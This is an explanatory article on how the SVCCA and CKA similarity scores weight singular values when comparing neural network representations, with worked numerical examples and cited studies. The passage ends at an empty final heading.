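# How SVCCA and CKA weight singular values, and why they disagree about whether two representations are similar

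## How are two neural network representations compared through their singular value decompositions?

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron outputs one number, its activation, and together these numbers form the network's internal description, or representation, of the input. Researchers often compare two representations to find out, for instance, whether networks that started from different random weights learned the same thing, or how much a layer changed during further training. A common way to compare them is with a similarity score, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for no relation. Two of the best known scores are SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis), which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues introduced in *SVCCA* (2017), and CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for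 this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019).

SVCCA and CKA are both still in use. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, call CKA the current standard and apply it to 16 language models, with SVCCA as a check. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes SVCCA as largely superseded for comparing networks that started from different random weights, but includes an SVCCA version of its own comparison. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) measures similarity with a variant of SVCCA.

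SVCCA and CKA can give the same pair of layers nearly opposite scores. Suppose two layers share one strong pattern of activity and differ in a dozen weak but not negligible ones. CKA is then close to 1 and SVCCA is close to 0. If the layers instead share the dozen weak patterns and differ in the strong one, CKA is close to 0 and SVCCA is close to 1.

Related disagreements occur in real networks, including over whether random seed or depth changes a representation more. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compared copies of BERT, a 12-layer language model, that differed only in their random seed. They used CKA and PWCCA, a relative of SVCCA that averages correlations with unequal weights. PWCCA placed the seventh layers of two copies further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy. CKA placed the seventh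 layer of one copy closer to its counterpart in the other than to layers 4 or 10 of its own copy.

### Why neurons cannot be paired off

A layer's representation is a table X of its activations on n examples, such as images or sentences, with one row per example and one column for each of the layer's p neurons. Both representations in a comparison use the same examples. SVCCA and CKA both start by centring X, which means subtracting each column's mean so that every neuron averages zero over the examples. From here on, X is always centred.

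Two layers can't be compared column by column, neuron 1 with neuron 1, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If you shuffle the neurons and shuffle their outgoing weights to match, the network computes exactly what it did before. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to find the right shuffle. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random starts, all of which reached between 58.6 and 58.9 per cent accuracy, and looked for each neuron's most correlated partner in another network. In the first layer, the best pairs correlated at nearly 1 and the worst at about 0.3.

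So some neurons have a match in the other network and others don't. Li and colleagues suggest one reason is that networks can cover the same space with different numbers of filters. For example, one network might use six filters to cover the space of human faces where another uses five, which leaves the sixth without a match. Li and colleagues conclude that networks learn common low-dimensional spaces but not the same individual axes within them.

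Later work has mostly weakened the case for matching neurons one to one. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) matched whole sets of neurons between networks trained from different seeds, and still found almost no similarity in deep networks. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a 2024 test on five independently trained GPT-2 language models, in which only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons met the threshold for being universal. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) counted pairs of neurons in different models that are each other's best match, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters. The number of such pairs grows roughly as the neuron count to the power 0.5 to 0.7, so ten times as many neurons give only three to five times as many pairs, and the matched share shrinks as models grow.

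Raghu and colleagues treat a neuron as a list of n responses, one per example, and a layer as the space spanned by its neurons' lists, which contains every weighted sum of those lists. In a small demonstration, they trained two networks on the same toy task from different random starts. The most active neurons of the two networks looked nothing alike, but after SVCCA recombined the neurons, the leading patterns matched almost exactly, apart from a flip of sign.

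### The singular value decomposition in a small case

Comparing spaces requires axes that do not depend on how a network distributes its patterns over neurons. The singular value decomposition (SVD) provides such axes. Here are two invented layers, already centred, that received the same four examples. Network A's layer has two neurons and network B's has three.

| Example | A, neuron 1 | A, neuron 2 | B, neuron 1 | B, neuron 2 | B, neuron 3 |
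|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 13 | 40 | 43 | 23 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 20 | −1 | −11 |
| 3 | −15 | −5 | −40 | −43 | −23 |
| 4 | −9 | −13 | −20 | 1 | 11 |

The SVD factors a representation X as U S V^T. The columns of U are the singular directions u_1, u_2, and so on. Each is a pattern of values over the examples, with length one and orthogonal to the others. The corresponding columns of V give how much each neuron contributes to each pattern. S contains the singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, in descending order. A component is a singular direction together with its singular value.

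For network A the decomposition comes out neatly:

- The first component has singular direction u_1 = (½, ½, −½, −½), singular value 30 and neuron direction (0.8, 0.6).
- The second has u_2 = (½, −½, ½, −½), singular value 10 and neuron direction (−0.6, 0.8).

The activation of neuron 1 on example 1 is the sum of the two components' contributions. The first contributes 30 × ½ × 0.8 = 12 and the second 10 × ½ × (−0.6) = −3, so the activation is 9.

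The first pattern, u_1, separates examples 1 and 2 from examples 3 and 4. If the first two were photographs of cats and the last two of dogs, u_1 would be the distinction between cats and dogs. The second pattern separates examples 1 and 3 from examples 2 and 4, perhaps indoor photographs from outdoor ones. Each neuron mixes the two distinctions, so we learn little here by looking at neurons one at a time.

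Squaring a singular value gives the component variance, λ_i, which is proportional to the share of the layer's total variance that the component explains. Network A has component variances of 900 and 100, or 90 and 10 per cent of the total, so the cat–dog component is dominant and the indoor–outdoor component is minor. "Minor" refers only to size, and the SVD does not show whether the network uses a small component.

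The Gram matrix XX^T, the n-by-n table of dot products between examples, contains the same information. In network A, the dot product of examples 1 and 2 is 9 × 15 + 13 × 5 = 200, so the network represents them as alike, while the dot product of examples 1 and 4 is −250. The eigenvectors of this table are the singular directions u_i, and its eigenvalues are the component variances. Multiplying X by its transpose cancels V, so the table depends on how the examples relate to each other and not on how each component is spread across neurons.

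### The overlap table

Network B has three neurons but only two components. Its singular directions are w_1 = (0.7, 0.1, −0.7, −0.1) and w_2 = (0.1, −0.7, −0.1, 0.7), with singular values 90 and 30. Like u_1 and u_2, these are lists of four numbers, and the first number in every list belongs to example 1. This is enough to compare the networks, and their different widths don't matter because width affects only V.

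Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, define the overlap of two singular directions as their squared dot product, M_ij = (u_i · w_j)². Since u_i and w_j each have mean zero and length one, their dot product is the correlation between the two patterns over the examples. M_ij is therefore the squared correlation, which runs from 0 for uncorrelated patterns to 1 for the same pattern. Squaring removes the sign, which the SVD leaves arbitrary because flipping the signs of both u_i and its neuron direction doesn't change X.

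| Overlap M_ij | B, component 1 (90% of variance) | B, component 2 (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| A, component 1 (90%) | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| A, component 2 (10%) | 0 | 0 |

The top row adds up to 1, so network B's two patterns can reproduce A's cat–dog pattern in full, but only when mixed (u_1 = 0.8 w_1 − 0.6 w_2). A score that used only the diagonal would miss the w_2 term, so a sensible score has to include every pair of components. The bottom row adds up to 0, so nothing in network B corresponds to A's indoor–outdoor pattern.

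How similar are the two layers, then? One has to boil the table down to one number, and a general recipe is

similarity = (sum over all i and j of a_i b_j M_ij) / normaliser

where a_i is a weight for component i of the first representation, b_j is a weight for component j of the second, and the normaliser scales the result so that a representation scores 1 against itself. When both representations have equally many components in play, one can use the square root of the sum of the a_i² times the square root of the sum of the b_j².

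Kornblith and colleagues wrote both CKA and plain canonical correlation analysis (CCA, the second step of SVCCA) in this form, and Kang and colleagues added the version of CCA that keeps only the leading components. SVCCA gives weight 1 to the components it keeps and 0 to the rest, while CKA weights each component by its variance. (For SVCCA the form is exact when one averages squared correlations. Raghu and colleagues average the correlations themselves.)

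The overlaps are the same in both cases, so SVCCA and CKA disagree only because they use different weights a and b. In the table, equal weights give a score of (0.64 + 0.36)/2 = 0.5, because B has one of A's two patterns. Weights of 9 and 1, in proportion to the component variances, give (81 × 0.64 + 9 × 0.36)/82, or about 0.67. The missing indoor–outdoor pattern now lowers the score very little, and most of the shortfall arises because B spreads the cat–dog pattern over a large and a small component.

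### What a score should ignore

The choice of weights determines which differences between representations affect the similarity score. This choice is usually described in terms of invariances, where an invariance means that a certain kind of change to a representation doesn't change the score. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists six kinds in common use, three of which matter here.

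Multiplying X by an orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects the space of neurons. Reordering the neurons is a special case. This preserves all distances and angles between examples and changes only V in the SVD, so the overlaps, the component variances, and any score computed from them stay the same. SVCCA and CKA both have this invariance. Kornblith and colleagues defend it by arguing that if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, as is common, training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals.

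A rotation-invariant score ignores how a representation is divided among individual neurons, so a network with one neuron for "cat" and a network that spreads "cat" over five hundred neurons can get a perfect score. This loses information if the individual axes are meaningful, and there is evidence that they are to some degree. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the neuron axes of different networks line up better than chance, which no rotation-invariant score could have detected. Klabunde and colleagues give the clearer example of word representations deliberately built so that each axis runs between two opposites, such as "bright" and "dark". Rotating these representations removes that meaning from the axes.

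**Uniform rescaling.** Multiplying every activation by the same positive number preserves the angles between examples and scales all distances by the same factor. Invariance to this rescaling is the least controversial of the three, and both scores have it. Network B's singular values are three times network A's, but this did not affect the result above because the calculation used only the 9 to 1 ratio between the component variances.

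**Any invertible linear map** can also stretch some directions more than others or shear the whole space, as long as the change can be undone. Such a map generally changes the distances and angles between examples. Raghu and colleagues, with good reason, want a score to ignore these maps. The next layer begins with a linear step, so its weights can absorb the inverse of the map and leave the network's output exactly the same.

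Stretching network A's activations tenfold along the neuron direction of its second component changes the component variances from 900 and 100 to 900 and 10,000. The equal-weight score stays at 0.5 because A's patterns still span the same space. The variance-weighted score drops from 0.67 to 0.06 because the indoor–outdoor pattern, which B lacks, now accounts for most of A's variance. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that such a gap can be arbitrarily large: for some pairs, a linear map predicts one representation perfectly from the other while CKA tends to zero.

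Kornblith and colleagues think this invariance is too broad. Networks trained by gradient descent learn high-variance directions of their input sooner than low-variance ones, so stretching a direction changes what a network would go on to learn, even if its current output stays the same. The researchers also observe that networks from different random starts develop similar large components, which suggests that scale is a property of the learned representation rather than an accident.

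The second argument is a theorem that any score unchanged by every invertible linear map gives the same value to all full-rank representations with at least as many neurons as examples. Such a layer has enough independent columns to build any pattern over the examples, so some linear map turns it into any other layer of that kind. The four-example case nearly meets this condition. Centring leaves only three independent patterns, so if both networks had a third active component, however faint, the equal-weight score would be 1 no matter what the networks computed. This is a practical problem because wide convolutional layers can have more neurons than the training set has examples.

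There is no obvious middle option between a score that is unchanged by rotations and one that is unchanged by every invertible linear map. Any invertible linear map is a rotation, followed by a separate stretch along each axis, followed by another rotation, so a score that is unchanged by rotations and by the rescaling of individual neurons is unchanged by all such maps. CKA is unchanged only by rotation and uniform rescaling. SVCCA is unchanged by a general linear map only if it keeps the same space of patterns after the map is applied, and a strong enough stretch can lift a discarded component over the threshold or push a retained one below it.

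## What does SVCCA measure, and what does its cut-off remove?

SVCCA discards the smallest components of each representation and then applies canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936. CCA finds a weighted sum of one layer's neurons and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the examples. Their correlation is the first canonical correlation, ρ_1. CCA then finds a second pair of weighted sums, each uncorrelated with the first sum from its own layer. It continues until there are as many pairs as there are components in the smaller of the two reduced representations.

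### Canonical correlations from the SVD

The SVD gives the answer without any search. Let X and Y be two centred representations with singular directions U_X and U_Y. A weighted sum of X's neurons is Xc, where c lists the weights, and substituting the SVD gives

Xc = U_X S_X V_X^T c = U_X g, where g = S_X V_X^T c

If no singular value is zero, every g has some c that produces it, though a pattern with a small singular value needs larger weights. Working with g instead of c therefore amounts to whitening, which means rescaling all components to equal variance, and S_X and V_X no longer appear in the problem.

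In the same way, a weighted sum of Y's neurons is U_Y h. If g and h have length one, the correlation between the two sums is g^T (U_X^T U_Y) h. The largest possible correlation is the largest singular value of U_X^T U_Y, and the other singular values are the other canonical correlations. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) derive the same result using covariance matrices in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*.

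The entries of U_X^T U_Y are the dot products between singular directions, which are the overlaps before squaring. For networks A and B, the first row is (0.8, −0.6) and the second is (0, 0), so the matrix has singular values 1 and 0. The 1 corresponds to A's cat–dog pattern, which B can reproduce, and the 0 to the indoor–outdoor pattern, which B lacks.

Canonical correlations are also the cosines of the angles between two subspaces. A and B each span a plane in the space of possible patterns. The planes share one line, so the first angle between them is 0° (cosine 1). They are otherwise perpendicular, so the second angle is 90° (cosine 0).

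But that shared line is weak evidence that the networks agree. Four centred examples leave three dimensions, and two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line, so any two networks with two components each would have had ρ_1 = 1 here. More examples reduce this effect without removing it. The tutorial for the original SVCCA code, reproduced as notebook.community's *Introduction*, compares 100 artificial neurons with 50 others on 2,000 examples. Every activation is a random number, yet the canonical correlations average 0.21. The tutorial recommends using five to ten times as many examples as neurons and comparing the result with a random baseline.

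### The mean and the mean square

Raghu and colleagues average the canonical correlations, while Kornblith and colleagues also use the average of their squares. Only the average of squares is a weighted sum of overlaps. For any matrix, the squared singular values add up to the same total as the squared entries, and the squared entries of U_X^T U_Y are the overlaps M_ij. So

(ρ_1² + … + ρ_r²) / r = (sum over all i and j of M_ij) / r

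where r is the number of components in the smaller representation. Every overlap has the same weight, whether it links two dominant components or two that are barely there.

The plain mean can't be calculated from the overlap table, because it also depends on the signs of the dot products, which squaring removes. The plain mean scores partial matches higher than the mean square does. If ten canonical correlations are all 0.5, their mean is 0.5 and their mean square is 0.25. If five are 1 and five are 0, both are 0.5.

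The plain mean also gives unrelated data a higher score than the mean squared correlation does. Two unrelated patterns over n examples have an expected overlap of 1/(n − 1). The tutorial's random data has 100 × 50 = 5,000 overlaps of about 1/1,999 each, which add up to about 2.5. Divided among the 50 canonical correlations, that sum means the mean squared correlation should be near 0.05, while the mean correlation was 0.21.

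### Why tiny components make CCA fragile

Whitening gives a component with singular value 0.01 the same weight as one with singular value 30. Suppose network A's indoor–outdoor component had a singular value of 0.01 instead of 10, and a second network was identical to this modified network A except that its tiny component followed the unrelated pattern (½, −½, −½, ½). The activations of both networks would be close to 12 or 9 in size, and none would differ between the networks by more than 0.008. But their canonical correlations would be 1 and 0, so CCA would give them a score of 0.5.

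Kornblith et al. and Kang et al. describe this problem in terms of the condition number, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. When this ratio is large, a slight change in the activations can change the canonical correlations a lot. The ratio is 3,000 in the example and 3 in the original network A. The original code adds a constant of 10^−10 in the whitening step, which keeps the calculation from failing but is far too small to matter in a case like this one.

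### The SVCCA procedure

Raghu and colleagues deal with tiny components by deleting them first. SVCCA has four steps:

1. Centre both representations and compute their SVDs.
2. In each representation, keep the smallest number of leading components that together explain 99 per cent of the variance. Call these numbers k_X and k_Y.
3. Apply CCA to what remains, which means taking the singular values of a k_X by k_Y matrix of dot products.
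4. Average the resulting canonical correlations.

In the general recipe, the cut-off gives each kept direction a weight of 1 and each dropped direction a weight of 0. SVCCA therefore uses only the top left corner of the overlap table, k_X rows by k_Y columns, and weights every entry in it equally.

A 99 per cent cut-off changes nothing for networks A and B, because their minor components hold 10 per cent of the variance. A 90 per cent cut-off would leave one component in each and a single overlap of 0.64. The mean squared correlation would rise from 0.5 to 0.64, and the mean correlation from 0.5 to 0.8. The means would rise because the cut-off removes the indoor–outdoor pattern, which has no match. But it would also remove the minor component that B needs to reproduce the cat–dog pattern in full, so that match would fall from 1 to 0.64.

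Raghu and colleagues noticed a mild case of this in their results. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales each neuron separately, so plain CCA should give a similarity of 1 between a layer's activations before and after it. The SVCCA scores were slightly below 1, because the rescaling changes which directions make up 99 per cent of the variance.

A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image, so a neuron can be defined as a whole filter or as a filter at one position. To compare two versions of the same layer, Raghu and colleagues treat each filter as a neuron and each position in each image as an example. A layer with 64 filters on a 16 by 16 grid then has 64 neurons and 256 examples per image. Positions in two different layers don't correspond, so to compare different layers they treat every filter at every position as a separate neuron, which gives the example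 layer 16,384 neurons and one example per image. To reduce the computation this requires, they apply a Fourier transform to each filter's output, which splits the calculation into small independent blocks if the dataset includes every shifted version of its images.

### Does the argument for the cut-off work?

Raghu and colleagues justify the cut-off by arguing that many low-variance directions are mainly noise, and that plain CCA can't distinguish noise from useful directions. They illustrate the second point with three imaginary representations. The small one has 50 dimensions. The other two have 200 each, of which 50 match the small one perfectly. The remaining 150 are noise in the noisy representation, and useful but different in the rich one. Comparing the small representation with either of the others gives 50 canonical correlations of 1, even though the rich one contains much more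 than the small one. They argue that applying SVD first distinguishes the noisy representation from the rich one.

It does so only in part. Suppose the cut-off works perfectly and reduces the noisy representation to its 50 real dimensions while leaving the rich one almost intact. The small representation still has 50 canonical correlations of 1 with each of them. SVCCA divides the total by the smaller of the two sizes, which is 50 both times, so both scores are still 1. The difference appears in the number of components that the SVD step keeps, about 50 against about 200, and the final score leaves this number out. (Dividing by the square root of the product of the two sizes would have given 1 and about 0.5.)

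The example does work when all the representations have the same size, say 200 dimensions. Suppose two noisy representations share their 50 real dimensions and have unrelated noise in the other 150, while two rich ones share 50 dimensions and each have 150 useful dimensions that the other lacks. Plain CCA gives both pairs 50/200 = 0.25. With an ideal cut-off, SVCCA gives the noisy pair 1 and leaves the rich pair at about 0.25, which is the distinction Raghu and colleagues wanted.

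The 99 per cent rule depends only on the running total of variance, not on where the spectrum drops, so it can keep noise that is much weaker than the real components. If the 50 real components are equally large, the cut-off removes all 150 noise components only if together they hold no more than 1 per cent of the variance, or at most about 1/300 of a real component's variance each. If each has a tenth of a real component's variance instead, the cut-off removes only 6 of the 150, and the noisy pair scores 50/194, or 0.26. SVCCA would then be almost no better than plain CCA, even though the gap between real and noise components would be obvious in a plot of the singular values.

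Morcos and colleagues ran a similar test on synthetic data, with fixed sets of shared signal dimensions and unshared noise dimensions. As the proportion of signal fell, the plain CCA mean increasingly underestimated the shared structure. SVCCA did better, but not as well as their own method, PWCCA, which replaces the cut-off with graded weights.

The cut-off is based on the assumption that directions with more variance are more useful. If a network computes something important with small activations, the cut-off removes it. The tutorial calls SVCCA and PWCCA heuristics and warns that low-variance directions may carry meaningful signal in some settings, such as networks whose neurons saturate.

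Training experiments by Morcos and colleagues offer some indirect support. Many canonical correlations between a layer and its final version keep changing long after the network's performance has levelled off. Morcos and colleagues found that the 100 directions that settled early stayed stable while the 100 least settled kept changing, which suggests that the network doesn't need the latter for its task. But they sorted the directions by stability, not variance, so the ones that kept changing may not be the ones SVCCA deletes.

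### Two ambiguities in the definition

The 99 per cent rule has two versions. In the main text, Raghu and colleagues keep enough directions to explain 99 per cent of the variance, which is measured by squared singular values. In the appendix, they keep enough to reach 99 per cent of the sum of the unsquared singular values. For network A, the first component makes up 90 per cent of the sum of the squared values and 75 per cent of the sum of the unsquared values.

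The gap between the two rules grows with the number of components. In a layer of 500 neurons whose singular values fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the first 54 components hold 99 per cent of the variance, but it takes 468 to reach 99 per cent of the summed singular values. If two such layers share only their first 50 singular directions, SVCCA is 50/54 = 0.93 under the variance rule and 50/468 = 0.11 under the singular-value rule.

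Later papers mostly follow the main text and use squared singular values, as *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) does. The tutorial, however, calculates its "fraction of variance explained" from unsquared ones. For a layer trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it reports that 20 of 500 components explain 51 per cent of the variance. The true figure must be higher, because squaring increases the share of the large components.

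The average is also ambiguous. Raghu and colleagues describe dividing the sum of the correlations by the size of the smaller layer. Read literally, this means the number of neurons, so a layer with 500 neurons and 54 kept components would have a similarity of 54/500, or 0.11, with itself. Kornblith and colleagues divide by the smaller number of kept components, which makes the self-similarity 1. Raghu and colleagues almost certainly did the same, since in their plots layers reach a similarity of 1 with their own final state at the end of training.

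### What common code computes

Much of the available code follows neither version of the 99 per cent rule. The main script in the official repository, Google's *(SV)CCA for Representational Insights in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), performs plain CCA, and users have to add the SVD step themselves by following the tutorial, which keeps a fixed 20 components. The SVCCA function in the *Analysis* module of Ecco, a library for studying language models, also keeps 20 by default. Spectre's *Comparator Svcca* applies a 99 per cent threshold, but by default it computes and averages only five canonical correlations.

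The official script also applies a default cut-off to the canonical correlations, which is easy to confuse with SVCCA's cut-off on variance. It sorts the correlations from high to low, keeps the highest ones until they make up 98 per cent of the total, and reports the mean of those it kept. Dropping the lowest correlations can only raise the score. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) reports SVCCA scores from this script with its defaults, after removing only directions with a variance below 10^−10, so its scores are closer to plain CCA with the lowest correlations dropped.

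Other papers depart from the definition. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) states the 99 per cent rule but reports results for 10 dimensions. *Looking Inside LLMs* replaces the mean with a sum of Fisher-transformed correlations. The Fisher transform grows without limit as a correlation approaches 1 (0.5 becomes 0.55, but 0.99 becomes 2.65), so a few near-perfect matches can dominate the total.

The tutorial shows how much such choices matter by comparing the second hidden layers of two networks trained separately on MNIST. Each layer has 500 neurons, and the comparison uses 10,000 test images. The last column gives the same calculation for random numbers.

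| Method | Two trained networks | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain CCA, mean of all 500 correlations | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Plain CCA, mean of the 20 highest | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| SVCCA with 20 components | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| PWCCA | 0.72 | 0.19 |

The same two layers score from 0.41 to 0.96, depending on the method. Picking the 20 highest correlations after CCA gives the highest score, but it more than doubles the score for random numbers. Keeping 20 components before CCA brings the random score close to zero, because 20 patterns have far fewer opportunities to match by chance than 500 do. This advantage of the cut-off holds whether or not the deleted components are noise.

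An SVCCA score therefore means little without the number of components kept and the number of correlations averaged. CKA has a similar problem because its variants can give very different scores for the same data. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) reports 12 distinct variants of CKA in five code repositories.

### What Raghu and colleagues found with SVCCA

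The best known early result from SVCCA is that layers settle into their final form in order, starting near the input, except for the very top layers. Raghu and colleagues found this by training a convolutional network and a residual network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and comparing each layer during training with every layer of the finished network. Based on this result, they proposed Freeze Training, which stops updating the lower layers one after another as training goes on. It saved computation and, over ten runs, slightly improved accuracy on new images.

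This order isn't limited to convolutional networks. Raghu and colleagues also report it in a recurrent language model, and Morcos and colleagues later found it in recurrent networks trained on two text collections. A NeurIPS 2017 reviewer of Raghu and colleagues' paper had doubted that the order was general, because it might come from the design of convolutional networks, whose early layers have fewer parameters.

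The other result is that a layer can need far fewer directions than it has neurons. Raghu and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from different random starts and used SVCCA to rank the directions in a fully connected layer of 512 neurons. They then projected the layer's output onto the top-ranked directions, without retraining. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with all 512. When they kept individual neurons instead, chosen at random or by highest activation, they needed far more dimensions to reach the same accuracy. The useful directions were also spread over many neurons, since keeping the 100 neurons most important to the top 20 directions gave lower accuracy than keeping those 20 directions.

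SVCCA ranks directions by how well they correlate between the two networks, so the experiment shows that a few shared directions are enough for the task. It doesn't test whether the low-variance components are noise. The same reviewer asked why the experiment needed two networks, and suggested the largest principal components of a single network as a baseline. The published comparison has only the two neuron baselines, so it doesn't show whether ranking by variance alone would have worked as well.

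## How does CKA weight the same directions?

CKA keeps every component and weights each one by its variance. It is usually defined without reference to components, as a comparison of two Gram matrices (tables of dot products between examples), and the weights come from that comparison.

### Comparing two Gram matrices

Both tables cover the same examples, so we can compare them entry by entry. The entry for examples 1 and 2 is 200 in network A and 504 in network B, and the entry for examples 1 and 4 is −250 in A and −504 in B. To measure how well the tables agree, CKA multiplies the two entries for each pair of examples and adds up the products. The sum is large when the pairs that one network represents as alike are also alike in the other.

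The sum also grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the size of each table:

CKA = (sum of products of matching entries of XX^T and YY^T) / (‖XX^T‖ × ‖YY^T‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries, so CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as a long list of numbers. For A and B, CKA is 4,957,200 / 7,380,000, or 0.67, which matches the earlier result from the variance weights.

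Without centring, the neurons' average activations would add a pattern that is constant over all examples. Any two networks share that pattern, so it could raise the CKA score even if nothing else matched. Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, added the centring step to an older measure of agreement between kernels (a kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two examples). Kornblith and colleagues point out that, with dot products as the kernel, the formula is the RV coefficient, which Robert and Escoufier published in 1976, and is also equivalent to Tucker's congruence coefficient from 1951.

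### The same number from the neurons

One can get the numerator without building either table. The entry of XX^T for examples k and l is the sum of X_ka X_la over all neurons a, so the numerator is

sum over k, l of (sum over a of X_ka X_la) × (sum over b of Y_kb Y_lb)

Changing the order of the sums gives

sum over a, b of (sum over k of X_ka Y_kb) × (sum over l of X_la Y_lb)

Both brackets now equal the dot product over the examples between neuron a of one layer and neuron b of the other, so the numerator is the sum of the squared dot products over all pairs with one neuron from each layer. Networks A and B have six such pairs, with dot products of 1440, 1008, 288, 1080, 756 and 216, and their squares again add up to 4,957,200.

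The identity shows that the numerator can't be negative, so CKA runs from 0 to 1. It also saves computation, because with 10,000 images and 500 neurons in each layer, there are only 250,000 dot products between neurons, while each Gram matrix has 100 million entries.

### From neurons to components

The SVD turns each Gram matrix into a sum over components. If λ_i and μ_j are the component variances of X and Y, and u_i and w_j their singular directions, then

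XX^T = sum over i of λ_i u_i u_i^T, and YY^T = sum over j of μ_j w_j w_j^T

Each u_i u_i^T is the Gram matrix of an imaginary layer with u_i as its only neuron. By the identity above, comparing it with w_j w_j^T gives the squared dot product (u_i · w_j)², which is the overlap M_ij. When X is compared with itself, each direction overlaps only with itself, so ‖XX^T‖ is the square root of the sum of the λ_i². Putting these together gives the form that Kornblith and colleagues derived:

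CKA = (sum over i and j of λ_i μ_j M_ij) / (√(sum of λ_i²) × √(sum of μ_j²))

CKA uses the general formula with a_i = λ_i and b_j = μ_j. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) states the weights as proportions of variance explained, which gives the same score because the total variances cancel.

Whitening both layers first makes every variance 1 and reduces CKA to the sum of all overlaps divided by √(k_X k_Y), where k_X and k_Y are the numbers of components. The mean squared CCA score divides the same sum by the smaller of k_X and k_Y. The two scores are equal when the layers have equally many components, and otherwise the CCA score is larger by a factor of √(larger/smaller). Up to this factor, the mean-square version of SVCCA is CKA applied after the cut-off and whitening.

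Because CKA doesn't whiten the representations, it also compares their variances. Suppose two layers have the same two singular directions, but the variances along them are in the ratio 9 to 1 in one layer and equal in the other. Every canonical correlation is 1, while CKA is 10/(√82 × √2), or 0.78.

CKA also works with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which replaces the dot product with a similarity that decreases with the distance between two examples. Kornblith and colleagues found that RBF and linear CKA gave similar results in most experiments. As the kernel's bandwidth grows, the similarity decreases more slowly with distance and RBF CKA converges to linear CKA. Alvarez (2026) estimates in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* that RBF CKA becomes nearly linear when the bandwidth is about the largest distance between any two examples.

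### Why the weighting is steeper than "by variance" suggests

CKA weights the overlap between two components, one from each layer, by the product of their variances. If two layers share a component of similar size, its weight is therefore roughly its variance squared. Network A's cat–dog component holds 90 per cent of the variance, but when A is compared with itself, that component contributes 810,000 of the 820,000 in the numerator, or 98.8 per cent.

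Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, worked out what this means for a damaged component. They take a representation X and replace the pattern of component k with random noise of the same variance. All other components stay as they were, so each still has an overlap of 1 with its original and 0 with the rest. With many examples, the noise has almost no overlap with anything. The numerator therefore loses λ_k², and the denominator stays the same because no variance has changed:

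CKA(X, damaged X) ≈ 1 − λ_k² / (sum of all λ_i²)

When one component is damaged, CKA falls by that component's share of the summed squared variances. Cloos and colleagues tested this on five sets of brain recordings from monkeys and other primates, damaging one component at a time, and the measured scores closely followed the formula. The formula also helps explain their finding that artificial data optimised for a high CKA captures the target's low-variance components last.

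They contrast CKA with Procrustes similarity, which measures how well one representation matches another after the best rotation. (The version here is called normalised Bures similarity.) It falls by the component's plain share of the variance, λ_k / (sum of all λ_i). For a layer with network A's two variances but many more examples, the formulas give these scores:

| Score after the damage | Noise replaces the 10% component | Noise replaces the 90% component |
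|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### A layer with a thousand components

Real layers have many more components, and their variances often fall off gradually. Kang and colleagues describe strongly decaying spectra as ubiquitous in neural recordings, and model them with variances that shrink as a power of the component's rank. In a simple example with 1,000 components, component i has variance 1/i, and SVCCA's 99 per cent cut-off keeps the first 928. The table gives each group's share of the total variance, of the sum of squared variances that CKA uses, and of the count of components that SVCCA uses.

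| Components | Share of variance | Share in CKA | Share in SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13% | 61% | 0.1% |
| First 10 | 39% | 94% | 1% |
| First 100 | 69% | 99.5% | 11% |
| All the rest | 31% | 0.5% | 89% |

CKA depends mostly on this layer's largest component, even though that component has only 13 per cent of the variance. Replacing it with noise would lower CKA to 0.39, whereas replacing component 100 would lower CKA by less than 0.0001. SVCCA weights the two components equally.

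With a steeper spectrum, the two scores depend on more similar sets of components but still weight them very differently. If the variances fall as 1/i², SVCCA's cut-off keeps only 57 components, and the first accounts for 92 per cent of CKA's total.

One clear benefit of this concentration is a lower score for unrelated data. For two unrelated layers with the 1/i spectrum, the chance overlaps of 1/(n − 1) add up to a CKA of about 34/(n − 1) (0.003 with 10,000 examples) and a mean-square SVCCA of about 928/(n − 1) (0.09). The 34 is the spectrum's participation ratio, a common measure of how many dimensions a representation effectively has. It is the square of the summed variances divided by the sum of the squared variances.

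### The case for counting scale

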